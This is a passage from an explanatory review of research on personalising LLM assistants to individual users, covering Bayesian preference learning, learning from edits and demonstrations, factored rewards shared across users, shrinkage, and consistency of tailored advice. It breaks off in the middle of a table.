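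With human users, the trained models also did better than the ideal assistant they had imitated. The ideal assistant assumes that people always choose the flight that suits them best, so one careless choice can make it rule out a person's real preferences. It would presumably do better if it allowed for mistakes, as the 80% and 30% in the earlier example do.

### Does the trained model hold a belief?

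A model could imitate the ideal assistant's recommendations without representing anything like a belief about the user. To check for such a belief, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the same models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, reporting mainly on Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on ideal guesses made the same recommendation as the ideal assistant 84% of the time, and when it disagreed, it usually leaned toward the ideal assistant's second choice rather than its last. The version trained on correct answers agreed with the ideal assistant 69% of the time.

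The researchers first used probes, simple formulas fitted to a model's internal activity to test whether some quantity can be read from it. From the middle layers onward, the probes could approximately recover the ideal assistant's belief from both trained versions, but hardly at all from untrained Gemma. The match was closer for the version trained on ideal guesses, with a divergence of 0.25 against 0.40 for the other trained version, where zero is a perfect match.

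Information can be present in a model without affecting what it does, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the belief directly. They averaged the model's internal activity over 500 conversations in which the evidence pointed strongly to one preference, such as a liking for low prices, and blended this average into the model's activity during other conversations. If the recommendation depends on the belief, it should change when the ideal assistant's would and stay the same otherwise. A model whose recommendation never changed would score about 0.5. The version trained on ideal guesses scored 0.77, and the one trained on correct answers scored 0.52. Blending in random activity of the same strength had almost no effect.

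Next, they gave each version the other's beliefs. Better beliefs raised the score of the version trained on correct answers from 0.52 to 0.61, but it still used them less well than the other version did. They also used the standard formula for expected utility to turn each version's decoded beliefs into recommendations. This raised agreement with the ideal assistant from 84% to 86% for the version trained on ideal guesses, and from 69% to 78% for the other. So the version trained on ideal guesses already makes nearly full use of its beliefs, and most of its remaining errors seem to come from the beliefs themselves. The version trained on correct answers encodes more about the user than its recommendations reflect.

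The researchers conclude that the better version is only partly a Bayesian decision-maker. Its belief is spread over many layers and words, and changing it in a single place had no effect. It also seems to gather evidence from all the past choices at once, instead of updating its belief after each one.

### Knowing the user's type without using it

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) find a similar gap between inferring and applying preferences in models without such training. In one of their tests, a model receives descriptions of four types of film viewer, then a new viewer's ratings of 50 films, one at a time. It has to judge which type the viewer is and predict how they would rate another film. The researchers removed titles and genres, so the model can rely only on the pattern of ratings.

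The table shows how far the models' probabilities were from those of an ideal reasoner, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

| | Llama 3B | Llama 70B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which type the viewer is | 61 | 45 | 61 | 47 |
| How they would rate the new film | 28 | 53 | 37 | 66 |

The larger models were better at identifying the type of viewer but further from the ideal when predicting the rating. Some gap is unavoidable, because the ideal reasoner had each type's full range of ratings while the LLMs had only averages, but this doesn't explain why the gap grew with model size. Overconfidence may be part of the reason, since in another test larger models given a series of coin tosses often moved their predictions too close to 0% or 100%. Telling a model which type it had judged most likely modestly improved the rating predictions of some models.

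BayesBench appeared in mid-2026, but Samanta and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are no newer than those in the flight study. Neither study shows how well the leading models of late 2026 learn from a user's choices. Both suggest that developers should test the model's final recommendation as well as its description of the user, because improving one does not guarantee improving the other.

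### Learning from edits

An edit can be more informative than a choice, since it shows which part of a proposal was wrong and what the user wanted instead. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced an early way to use edits without retraining the model. Their framework, PRELUDE, turns past edits into a written preference that guides the next draft. Their method for doing this, CIPHER, works as follows:

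1. For each new task, the system finds up to five similar past tasks and the preferences it recorded for them.
2. An LLM combines these into one description and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the user changed a lot, the LLM writes a short description of a preference that would explain the edits. If the user changed little or nothing, the system keeps the description it used.
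5. The system stores the description with the task.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user's preferred style depended on the source of the text, which CIPHER was not told. The preferred style was, for example, a story for young children when the source was a news article and bullet points when it was a Wikipedia page. Over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. A system given the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%.

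Two simpler methods inferred a single preference for all tasks. They led to 20% and 35% *more* editing of summaries than learning nothing, probably because a style preferred for children's stories makes a summary of a research paper worse. A travel assistant could make the same mistake if it applied preferences learned from a user's business trips to family holidays.

There is little evidence from real people, and none of the participants were expressing their own preferences. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the best alternative's in 73% of the pairs. Three others edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers gave them and left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged.

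These tests concern writing, but the method also applies to decisions. *DoubleAgents* (2025) has an LLM summarise a user's edits to an assistant's plans and actions as well as its emails. In one example, the user removes Tracy and Jack from a list of people to contact but keeps Tanya and Adam, both faculty members. The user may want to contact only faculty, or may already have spoken to Tracy and Jack. More edits would help to distinguish between these explanations, just as more choices distinguish travellers who put price first from those who put speed first.

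The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance in decisions. CIPHER counts how many words or parts of words the user inserted, deleted or replaced. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in an itinerary alters one word but may save the traveller from buying a useless ticket. A system that ignored small edits would learn nothing from that correction. A user who changes nothing may not have checked the plan, just as some people grant app permissions without thinking.

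*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses three ways to train a model on edits. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited version, train it to prefer the edited version to the original, or use the amount of editing as a measure of how bad the original was. The best choice depends on the user. If someone fixes only the worst problem in an itinerary, the edited version is better than the original but still isn't a good example to imitate.

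A developer may not know in advance what kind of user a model will have, so Misra and colleagues train several versions and use a program to choose among them during deployment. The program usually picks versions whose output has needed little editing so far, but occasionally tries the others. In tests with simulated users, this combination did better across a range of settings than relying on one way of interpreting the edits. Training the versions takes a moderately large set of past edits, which may have to come from many users, but choosing among the versions takes much less feedback from each new user.

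### Learning from fewer than ten examples

Users can also show a model what they want by doing the task themselves. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, which trains a model on fewer than ten such demonstrations by turning them into many comparisons. DITTO first trains the model briefly on the user's demonstrations, then has it answer the same requests. It treats each demonstration as better than all of the model's answers, and later answers as better than earlier ones. It then trains the model on these comparisons, collects new answers and repeats the process.

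Sixteen people tested DITTO by writing or editing four emails each. They then compared emails on new subjects without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, no information about the user | 27.3% |
| GPT-4, with a prompt the user wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, with the four emails in the prompt | 51.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to imitate the four emails | 55.5% |
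| Mistral 7B, trained with DITTO | 68.8% |

Four examples guided GPT-4 slightly better than the participants' own instructions did, even though many participants were PhD students with prompting experience. This fits Ellis and Huang's finding that people have trouble putting their preferences into words. In a separate test on existing emails and blog posts, extra examples helped less after the third.

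Examples also worked much better than comparisons in a test with one person. One of the researchers wrote four emails and then judged 500 pairs of the model's answers. Training on the 500 judgements gave worse results than using DITTO with the four emails. The likely reason is that none of the model's answers resembled what the researcher wanted, so choosing the better of two gave the model little information about it. The same problem could affect a travel assistant that only offers variations on one kind of trip.

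DITTO can learn from a few examples of a person's writing, but the same number of decisions would give a model much less to learn from. An email contains hundreds of small choices about wording and tone, whereas a booking may be a single choice among three flights. DITTO also assumes that a person's own example is better than any imitation by the model. That's reasonable for emails but more doubtful for decisions, since an assistant might find a better flight than the one the person booked.

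Training on so few examples also made the model lose some general abilities. It often refused to write computer programs, saying it had no idea how. Shaikh and colleagues solved this by keeping the personalized training in a separate component and switching it off for unrelated requests.

### Learning from requests for changes

Many users ask for a shorter reply or a missing step instead of editing the reply or writing an example. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these requests to adjust the model's internal activity, without retraining or a written description of the user.

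UPSHIFT records the model's activity during its first reply and during a reply that follows the user's feedback, then subtracts the first from the second. In a single conversation, the difference may mostly reflect the topic or a corrected factual error. UPSHIFT therefore averages the differences over many conversations, which should cancel out one-off changes and leave the user's recurring preferences. When the same user makes a new request, it adds a small multiple of this average to the model's activity.

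The researchers created 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles and had each hold 60 four-round conversations with a model. They then tested the model on ten new topics per user. Another LLM, which had the user's profile, judged which replies the user would prefer. The best version of UPSHIFT raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating from 1364 to 1605, a gap that corresponds to winning about four in five comparisons.

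Not all of this improvement was specific to the user. In a separate test with just five target users, adjusting Qwen3-8B with the user's own direction worked better than using directions taken from other users, but only by 32 to 72 points. These figures aren't directly comparable with the overall gain of 241 points, but they suggest that much of the gain came from changes that most of the simulated users would have liked. Reversing a user's direction made the replies considerably worse, which confirms that the direction captures something useful, but not that it is specific to the user.

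The test gave UPSHIFT 60 conversations per user, so it doesn't show how well the method works after only a few. The test also involved no real users. A developer needs access to the model's internal activity and may have to recalculate the directions after each update. A single direction can't represent a preference that depends on the situation, such as wanting detail about medical options but not about restaurants.

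### When preferences change

All of these methods use past behaviour to guide later decisions, so something about the user has to stay the same.

| Method | What it learns from | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating in the flight task | Choices | The user's weight for each feature, through every round |
| CIPHER | Edits | What the user wants in similar tasks, though it can differ between kinds of task |
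| DITTO | Demonstrations | What the user wants in the setting the examples come from |
| UPSHIFT | Requests for changes | Some part of what the user asks for, across conversations and topics |

CIPHER's assumption is the easiest to satisfy because it allows one person to want different things in different situations. CIPHER can also learn changed preferences from new edits, but it has no rule for setting aside old ones. *Promptile* (2026), a system for reusing parts of earlier prompts, revises its stored preferences more directly. If a user keeps rewriting a preference, Promptile saves the new version and suggests it first in similar situations. If the user often rejects a preference, Promptile gives it lower priority in those situations.

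A Bayesian assistant that assumes fixed preferences can be very slow to detect a change. Suppose the user from the first example chooses cheap flights ten times as a student, then gets a well-paid job and starts choosing fast ones. With the same percentages as before, the assistant needs eight fast choices before it assigns speed-first the higher probability. At four flights a year, that takes two years.

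One remedy is to give older choices less weight. If the assistant reduces the weight of all earlier choices by a fifth whenever a new one arrives, three choices of fast flights are enough to change its estimate of what the traveller prefers. But the estimate would also change for a thrifty traveller who took three fast flights in a row because an employer was paying.

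## How can other people's feedback reduce what each user must give?

A user who books four flights a year gives an assistant little to learn from, but the choices of thousands of other travellers can help if people's tastes have something in common. The usual assumption is that each person's taste is a mixture of a few patterns that many people share. One traveller may care mostly about price and another mostly about speed, but both weigh the two against each other. An assistant can learn the patterns from everyone, and then it only has to find out how much each one matters to the new user.

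### Splitting the reward in two

In symbols, the reward for user u is:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + w₂ · φ₂(x, y) + …

As before, x is the request and y the answer. The function φ (phi) scores each answer on each shared pattern, with the same scores for every user. The vector w_u is a short list of weights that show how much user u cares about each pattern. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two answers' rewards, w_u · (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)), into the probability that the user prefers y₁.

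Suppose the patterns are cheapness and speed, and a user's weights for them are 0.8 and 0.4. One flight scores 1 point higher than another on cheapness and 0.5 points lower on speed. The difference in reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.6, so the user has a 65% chance of preferring the cheaper flight. For a hurried user with weights of 0.2 and 1.2, the same scores give a difference of −0.4 and a 40% chance.

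This split greatly reduces how much the system has to learn about each person. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes each answer with 4,096 numbers taken from an existing reward model. A separate reward for one person would need a weight for each of those numbers, but a few pieces of feedback can only roughly determine five or six weights.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, prove a version of this for a simplified form of their own method. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra error for a new user is at most:

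√((D² + D·K²) / N) + √(K / m)

D is how many numbers describe each answer, K is the number of shared patterns, N is the number of earlier users, and m is the number of answers from the new user. The left-hand term is the error in the shared patterns, and it shrinks as more people contribute data. The right-hand term is the error in the new user's weights, which depends on K rather than the much larger D. Halving this second error takes four times as many answers from the new user.

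### Learning the patterns

At the start, the developer knows neither the patterns nor anyone's weights. They need a set of comparisons labelled with who made each one, which can form a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of answers, and most cells empty. The developer then fits φ and the weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Recommender systems have long used the same idea to predict what someone will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes.

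Training is unstable because only the product of φ and the weights affects the predictions. For example, doubling every score and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called PReF. It starts with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main patterns in a table, then refines the result while penalising large weights. Leaving out either step made the results vary more between training runs.

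Nobody has to name the patterns in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest on each pattern and asked it to label the pattern. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resembled the traits the researchers had given their simulated users.

PReF needs several people to judge the same pairs of answers, and few datasets have this overlap. PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, has almost no overlap because participants judged replies in their own conversations. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had an LLM play the participants and supply 50 judgements per prompt. This is why most of PReF's results come from simulated users.

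### Fitting the weights of a new user

For a new user, the system keeps φ fixed and adjusts only the weights. If the user in the example chose the faster flight, the system would lower their weight for cheapness and raise their weight for speed. Adjusting the weights is ordinary logistic regression, which is fast and has a single best solution.

PReF also chooses its questions to suit each user. It finds the combination of the user's weights that is most uncertain, then generates two replies that differ mainly in that respect. If earlier answers show that a user likes short replies but not whether they like formal ones, PReF can offer two short replies, one formal and one casual. With questions chosen this way, 15 answers were as useful as more than 40 answers to random questions. Extra patterns can describe people more precisely, but they also take more answers to fit. With 40 answers per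 user, using more than six patterns brought little improvement.

One version of PAL instead represents each user's taste as an ideal point. The closer an answer is to that point, the more the user likes it. Each ideal point is a mixture of K prototypes shared by all users. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL's other version is a special case of the factored reward.

| | PReF | LoRe | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
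| What users share | Base reward functions | Base reward functions, built on an existing reward model | Prototype tastes and a measure of how similar answers are |
| What the system fits for each user | One weight per function, which can be negative | One weight per function, none negative, adding up to one | One weight per prototype, none negative, adding up to one |
| Feedback from a new user | 10 comparisons | 9 comparisons | 10 comparisons |
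| Result with artificial preferences | Replies beat unpersonalised ones 80% of the time | Predicted 93% of choices, against 86% for one shared reward | Predicted 92% of choices, against 55% for earlier methods |

These results come from different tests, so they don't show which method is best. PAL's test was the easiest to personalise for. Its researchers used summaries of Reddit posts and assumed that most users always prefer the longer summary and the rest always prefer the shorter one, so ten answers only have to reveal which of two groups a user belongs to. PAL did much worse in tests run by the other two teams. In Bose and colleagues' test on new PRISM users, it predicted 59% of choices, slightly fewer than a single reward for everyone did. Researchers may put less effort into tuning a competing method, although Shenfeld and colleagues gave each method the same number of tuning runs.

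Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with written instructions, using PRISM participants' descriptions of how they wanted an LLM to behave. Replies that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 62% of the time, while PReF's replies did so 77% of the time after five comparisons. An LLM judged the replies instead of the participants, but the result fits the evidence that people have trouble putting their preferences into words.

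### Training a model to adapt quickly

Another approach, called meta-learning, is to train a model on many users so that it learns how to learn about a new one. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) treats each user as a separate small task. The model's prompt contains a few of one user's past comparisons, followed by a new request. Training makes the answer that this user would prefer more likely and the other answer less likely. For example, a user who would rather take their children to a museum than go on a bar crawl should get a family-friendly plan for a trip to Mexico. Because the user changes from one training example to the next, the model can't do well by memorising what is popular.

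Collecting enough comparisons from real people would be expensive, so Singh and colleagues generated more than a million from simulated users. They found that the data had to be varied and consistent. For variety, an LLM listed different ways to answer a question, such as learning to cook from videos, from a recipe book or in a class, and wrote an answer for each. Consistency was harder, because a short description of a person leaves out many preferences. A simulated user whose description didn't mention food might prefer a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. The researchers had an LLM fill these gaps by choosing a preference at random and adding it to the description. The average uncertainty of the users' choices fell from 0.64 to 0.13, on a scale where a coin toss is 0.69.

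With simulated users, the trained model's answers beat the original model's 83% of the time. This rose to 90% when the trained model first wrote a description of the user from the comparisons and then used it to answer. Giving the original model the user's true description achieved 91%, so the trained model recovered nearly everything useful from the comparisons. Users can read and correct these descriptions, as they can with CLIPR's written rules.

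*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) uses neural processes, networks that learn to make predictions from any number of observations. The system converts each of the user's comparisons into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and gives the result to the reward model as a summary of the user. In a small artificial example with two types of user, it predicted 75% of choices with no feedback, the same as a single reward model shared by all users. This rose to 80% after one comparison, 94% after five and 97% after ten.

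Their analysis measures how much feedback is wasted on pairs where everyone would make the same choice, such as two flights where one is both cheaper and faster. Suppose half of all users always choose the more helpful answer and the other half always choose the more honest one. If the two types disagree on every pair, one comparison identifies the user's type. If they disagree on only a quarter of pairs, the best guess after one random comparison is still wrong about 37% of the time. Pairs where the types agree also make data from earlier users less useful. A reward model trained on pairs where the types disagreed half the time was much worse at telling them apart than one trained on pairs where they always disagreed.

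### Adjusting the model itself

All of these patterns describe what users like. The patterns can also be ways of changing the LLM, as in LatentPersonal, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* in September. It builds on LoRA, a common method that adapts an LLM by adding the product of two small matrices, B and A, to each of its large weight matrices. LatentPersonal puts a short list of numbers for the user, z_u, between them:

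W_u = W + B · diag(z_u) · A

W is the original matrix, and diag(z_u) is a matrix with the user's numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each number makes one of the shared changes stronger or weaker, and a zero turns that change off. The system learns A and B from many users. For a new user, a small network calculates z_u directly from one to eight examples of replies that suit them. With one example, this took about 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds to train a separate LoRA for the user.

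Learning from other people seems to help most when a user has given almost no feedback. On HiCUPID, a test of personal assistants, the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.57 for how well its replies reflected the user. With one example, LatentPersonal scored 5.95 and the next-best method 5.64. With eight examples, LatentPersonal scored 6.24 and a separate LoRA 6.26. On PRISM, putting eight examples in the prompt worked slightly better than LatentPersonal.

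LatentPersonal also penalises user vectors that stray from a common starting distribution. The penalty limits how much the system can infer from the details of one example. Without it, LatentPersonal's HiCUPID score with one example fell to 4.57.

### Doing without other users' data

Some methods learn about the user only from that user, which helps to show how much borrowing is worth. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, steer a model while it writes and leave its weights frozen. For each candidate token, the system adds the model's usual probability to a reward that estimates how much the user would like the text so far:

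score = probability + ω · reward

ω (omega) sets how strong the steering is. Values around 1 worked best, and higher values made the text worse. The system writes two replies at once. One follows its current estimate of the user's taste, and the other also favours tokens whose effect on the reward is uncertain. The user picks the reply they prefer, and the system updates the reward before the next request.

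T-POP starts with an untrained reward for every user, so it needs more feedback than PReF. In tests, GPT-4o simulated users who wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting replies. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 rounds, and performance peaked after 40 to 60. T-POP's replies then beat the original model's 94% of the time, but naming the trait in the prompt achieved about 89%. Few people would read 20 pairs of replies to convey a trait they could name in one word, so the method would be more useful for tastes that are hard to describe. It also tolerates mistakes, since reversing 30% of the simulated user's choices barely lowered its scores. A developer could presumably combine the two methods by starting T-POP's reward from patterns learned from other people.

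*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserAlign, which takes its features from a general-purpose text or image model. For each request, UserAlign generates 20 texts or 40 images and has the user compare pairs until it can pick one. It learns quickly because it assumes that users never make mistakes, so each comparison rules out every set of weights that contradicts it. Its main drawback is that it treats each request separately, so a user who makes ten comparisons to choose a dinner has to start again the next evening.

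Privacy is another reason to avoid borrowing. Park, Kim and Moon (2026) warn in *PRISP* that components trained on one person's data can reveal information about that person when reused for someone else. PRISP generates a starting point from a written description of the task, then trains on ten items from the user's own history. With a small LLM, it averaged 0.378 on tasks such as predicting product ratings and writing headlines, while two methods that combine components from other users averaged 0.310 and 0.323, so borrowing isn't always the better choice. A factored reward probably reveals less about any one person than a component trained only on their data, but building it still requires collecting many people's choices.

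### Tests with real people

Real people have tested some of these methods, either by judging the results or by making the choices that a method had to predict.

| Method | People | Feedback from each person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 28 volunteers | 15 comparisons | Replies beat GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries | 20 new annotators | 50 comparisons | Predicted 67% of choices, against 64% for one shared reward |
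| LoRe, PRISM | 643 new participants | About 4 examples | Predicted 71% of choices, against 61% for one shared reward |
| FSPO | 50 participants | A few comparisons | Answers beat the original model's 68% of the time |
| UserAlign, dinner suggestions | 120 participants | 10 comparisons for one request | Suggestions beat GPT-4o's usual ones 86% of the time |

LoRe's result on PRISM is the strongest evidence that other people's feedback can replace some of a user's own. The patterns came from 643 earlier participants, and four examples from a new person improved predictions by ten percentage points. The gain on Reddit summaries was only two to six points, even with 50 comparisons per person. The likely reason, according to Chen and colleagues, is that the annotators who judged the summaries followed a strict rubric, so their choices partly reflect the rubric rather than their own tastes. PRISM's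 participants, by contrast, judged replies in their own conversations.

PReF's result is encouraging because its patterns came entirely from simulated users and still helped real ones. The estimate comes from 28 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%. FSPO also worked for real users, but its win rate dropped from 83% with simulated users to 68% with real ones. This may be because Singh and colleagues made their simulated users unusually consistent, while real people often contradict their own stated preferences, as they did in the flight study by Qiu and colleagues.

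UserAlign had the highest win rate without using anyone else's feedback, but its task was easier. It had to find one good suggestion among 20 for the same request that the user had just made ten comparisons for, whereas PReF had to apply what it had learned to new requests. Choosing the comparisons well accounts for only part of UserAlign's win rate, since ten random comparisons achieved 77%.

Most of these tests concern which replies people like, and knowing that someone prefers short, informal replies doesn't help an assistant choose a flight for them. The dinner suggestions come closest to decision support. To use a factored reward for flights, a developer would need data on which flights many travellers chose. A booking company would have that data, but the maker of a general assistant might not.

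### How far to trust a few answers

A new user needs recommendations before giving any feedback. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with the average of all existing users, much as a film service does with a new account. As answers arrive, the estimate should move from the average toward what the answers suggest. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it shrinks the distance between the individual's estimate and the average. A simple rule is:

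estimate = n/(n + k) · (the user's own answers) + k/(n + k) · (the average user)

Here n is the number of answers, and a larger k means that more answers are needed to give the user's own data the same weight. With k = 10, that weight is one third after five answers and one half after ten. If tastes and errors both follow a bell curve, the best k is the variance of the error in a single answer divided by the variance of taste between people. The best k is therefore larger when people answer carelessly and smaller when their tastes differ widely.

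The methods in this section work similarly but don't use this exact rule. LatentPersonal's penalty pulls users toward a common distribution, and Kobalczyk and colleagues' system learns from its training data how much to infer from a given number of comparisons. PReF's penalty pulls the weights toward zero, which represents someone with no preferences and is therefore a less useful starting point than the average user.

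Shrinkage improves estimates on average, but it can make them worse for unusual people. Suppose the average traveller would pay $20 to save an hour, and a new user's answers consistently suggest $110. In the earlier list of flights, the one-stop flight costs $270 more than the cheapest one and is about three hours faster, or $89 for each hour saved, so this user should take it. With k = 10, the estimate after five answers is only $50 an hour, and the assistant recommends the cheapest flight until the user has given 33 answers. A user whose answers suggest $25 an hour gets the right recommendation, the cheapest flight, from the start.

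With five answers and k = 10, shrinkage gives a smaller expected error for everyone whose taste is within two standard deviations of the average. Under the bell-curve assumption, that is about 95% of people. The other 5% would be better off if the assistant used only their own answers. A developer who checks only the average error won't see that shrinkage makes the results worse for this group.

### People whose tastes the patterns leave out

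A user whose taste is far from the average can correct the system by giving more answers, but only if the shared patterns can express that taste. Suppose φ covers only price and speed, and a traveller chooses flights by how much carbon dioxide they produce. The system will fit the traveller's choices using price and speed, and its predictions will stay poor however many answers the traveller gives. PReF's method of choosing questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because it selects them based on uncertainty about the weights of the patterns it already has.

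Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL can't adapt to users who fall outside the range of mixtures its prototypes allow. PAL and LoRe narrow this range by not allowing negative weights. If every base function in LoRe favours shorter layovers, no mixture of them can describe a traveller who likes a long layover because it leaves time to see the city. PReF could describe that traveller by using a negative weight.

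The data can also leave out unusual people before training starts. When Singh and colleagues found that their simulated users disagreed with each other too much, they regenerated the data, because some overlap between users helps the model transfer what it learns. This may help most users, but it removes examples of the people hardest to serve. In their tests on real choices, Bose and colleagues left out PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations and summary annotators with fewer than 50 judgements. The people who remain may differ from those who use an assistant only occasionally.

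Tests with simulated users can easily miss what happens to people who don't fit the shared patterns. Bose and colleagues simulated users by mixing ten existing reward models, so every user fit the patterns by construction. LoRe's advantage over a shared reward grew as these users differed more, from three percentage points for the most uniform group to seven for the most diverse. This shows the value of personal weights only for users who fit the shared patterns.

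Chen and colleagues suggest that a system could keep learning new prototypes as new kinds of user arrive, but this requires time and enough similar users for a new pattern to emerge. Meanwhile, an assistant could check how well the fitted weights predict each new answer before training on it. If the predictions are still poor after 10 or 20 answers, the assistant could rely less on the shared patterns and ask the user an open question about what they are looking for.

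## Does tailoring decisions to each user make them less consistent?

Tailoring is meant to give different people different decisions, so a difference between two users is not necessarily a fault. A system is consistent if its decisions stay the same when nothing that should affect them has changed. With tailoring, the user's needs and preferences should affect them too. In a choice between two health insurance plans, for example, the system can recommend different plans to users with different medical needs, but it should recommend the same plan to users who don't differ in any relevant way.

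Suppose plan A costs $1,200 a year and has a $3,000 deductible, while plan B costs $1,920 and has a $500 deductible. Both plans pay for all care above the deductible.

| Care needed in the year | Total cost with plan A | Total cost with plan B |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $1,200 + $300 = $1,500 | $1,920 + $300 = $2,220 |
| $4,000 | $1,200 + $3,000 = $4,200 | $1,920 + $500 = $2,420 |

An assistant should recommend plan A to someone who needs $300 of care and plan B to someone who needs $4,000. The plans cost the same for someone who needs $1,220 of care. A person's attitude to risk can also change the advice. Someone with an 80% chance of needing $300 of care and a 20% chance of needing $4,000 would pay $2,040 on average with plan A and $2,260 with plan B. A cautious person might pay the extra $220 on average because plan B never costs them more than $2,420.

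The arithmetic, however, must be the same for everyone. If an assistant mistakenly told someone who needs $4,000 of care that plan A would cost them $2,200, they would buy the wrong plan, and the error would look like ordinary tailoring.

Users can reasonably expect four kinds of consistency from an assistant:

| Demand | In the insurance example |
|---|---|
| The same answer when a question is reworded | "Which plan should I get?" and "Which plan would suit me?" lead to the same plan. |
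| The same preference applied over time | A user who mentions in January that they hate surprise bills gets advice that reflects this in November. |
| The same facts for every user | Everyone who asks gets the same totals for the same amount of care. |
| Equal treatment of users whose relevant circumstances match | Two people with the same expected care, savings and attitude to risk get the same plan. |

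Tailoring could conflict with any of these. The conflict is a real trade-off if no method can improve either tailoring or consistency without worsening the other. If a better method improves both, the conflict came from the old method's errors.

### The same facts for every user

Information about a user can change a model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with that user. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, cite an earlier experiment in which one LLM's accuracy on questions with a correct answer was 62% for Obama supporters and 54% for Trump supporters. They propose a requirement called truth invariance:

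Truth(aᵢ) = Truth(aⱼ) = y*

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the answers that users from any two social groups get to the same question, and y* is the correct answer. The explanations can differ in tone and detail, but both must contain the correct answer. Separately, each answer must suit the style its user prefers.

The researchers train a model to do both with this reward:

reward = t + λ₁ · p − λ₂ · |t − t̄|

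Here, t is the answer's accuracy, p is its fit with the preferred style, and t̄ is the average accuracy across all groups. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much style and equality count. Suppose seven of eight groups get a correct answer and λ₂ is 1, ignoring style. The average accuracy is 0.875, so the reward is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 for each correct answer and 0 − 0.875 = −0.875 for the wrong one. Without the penalty, the rewards would be 1 and 0, so the penalty strengthens the incentive to correct the wrong answer. If all eight answers were wrong, there would be no gap to penalise, which is why the reward also needs the accuracy term.

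The training objective also includes the logarithm of each group's total reward. Raising a group's total from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to this term, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.29. The objective therefore increases most when the model improves its answers for the groups it serves worst.

Nguyen and colleagues created training examples by having an LLM answer each question for eight simulated users from different groups. The system compared the answers and gave feedback on where they disagreed, and the LLM could revise them for up to four rounds. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on these examples, giving more weight to answers with higher rewards. After training, the model answers each user separately, without comparing the answers.

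The table shows the results when the prompt specified the user's preferred style. The gap is the difference between average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group. GPT-4o judged how well the answers matched the style.

| Test | Accuracy, before → after | Gap, before → after | Style match, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 33% → 47% | 6.1 → 3.3 points | 69% → 70% |
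| StereoSet (social stereotypes) | 32% → 79% | 10.0 → 1.5 points | 74% → 79% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 75% → 83% | 8.1 → 7.4 points | 69% → 70% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 73% → 85% | 1.1 → 0.8 points | 69% → 76% |

All three measures improved together on every test, so most of the conflict between tailoring and accuracy seems to have been an error. The clearest example is mathematics, where specifying a style lowered the model's accuracy from 48% to 33% before training, but only from 51% to 47% afterward.

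A simpler remedy is to have the model answer without information about the user, then rewrite the answer in the user's style. In mathematics, this achieved 48% accuracy, but the style match fell from 69% to 18%. Someone who tried only this method would conclude that accuracy and personalisation are hard to combine.

The gap on MMLU-Pro barely shrank, although accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 67% to 76%. The rewriting method's gap there was only 1.7 points, but its worst-served group did no better. Its gap was small partly because the other groups did worse, so a small gap alone is weak evidence of fairness.

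The evidence is limited because an LLM invented the users, the researchers trained only one small model, and the largest improvement was on StereoSet, whose training questions the model had practised on. The tests also cover only questions with a correct answer. In the insurance example, this kind of training could keep the totals correct but couldn't determine how much a user should pay to avoid risk. A developer could also have an ordinary program calculate the totals, which would give every user the same figures.

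### The same answer to a reworded question

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) measured the payment at which six LLMs would accept an inconvenience for a user. In one scenario, the user has arrived for an appointment and can get a partial refund by waiting another hour. The researchers varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 and estimated the amount at which each model accepted half the time. They then changed how the prompt presented the offer.

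| Model | Standard prompt | User writes in the first person | Model reasons first | Prompt in Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
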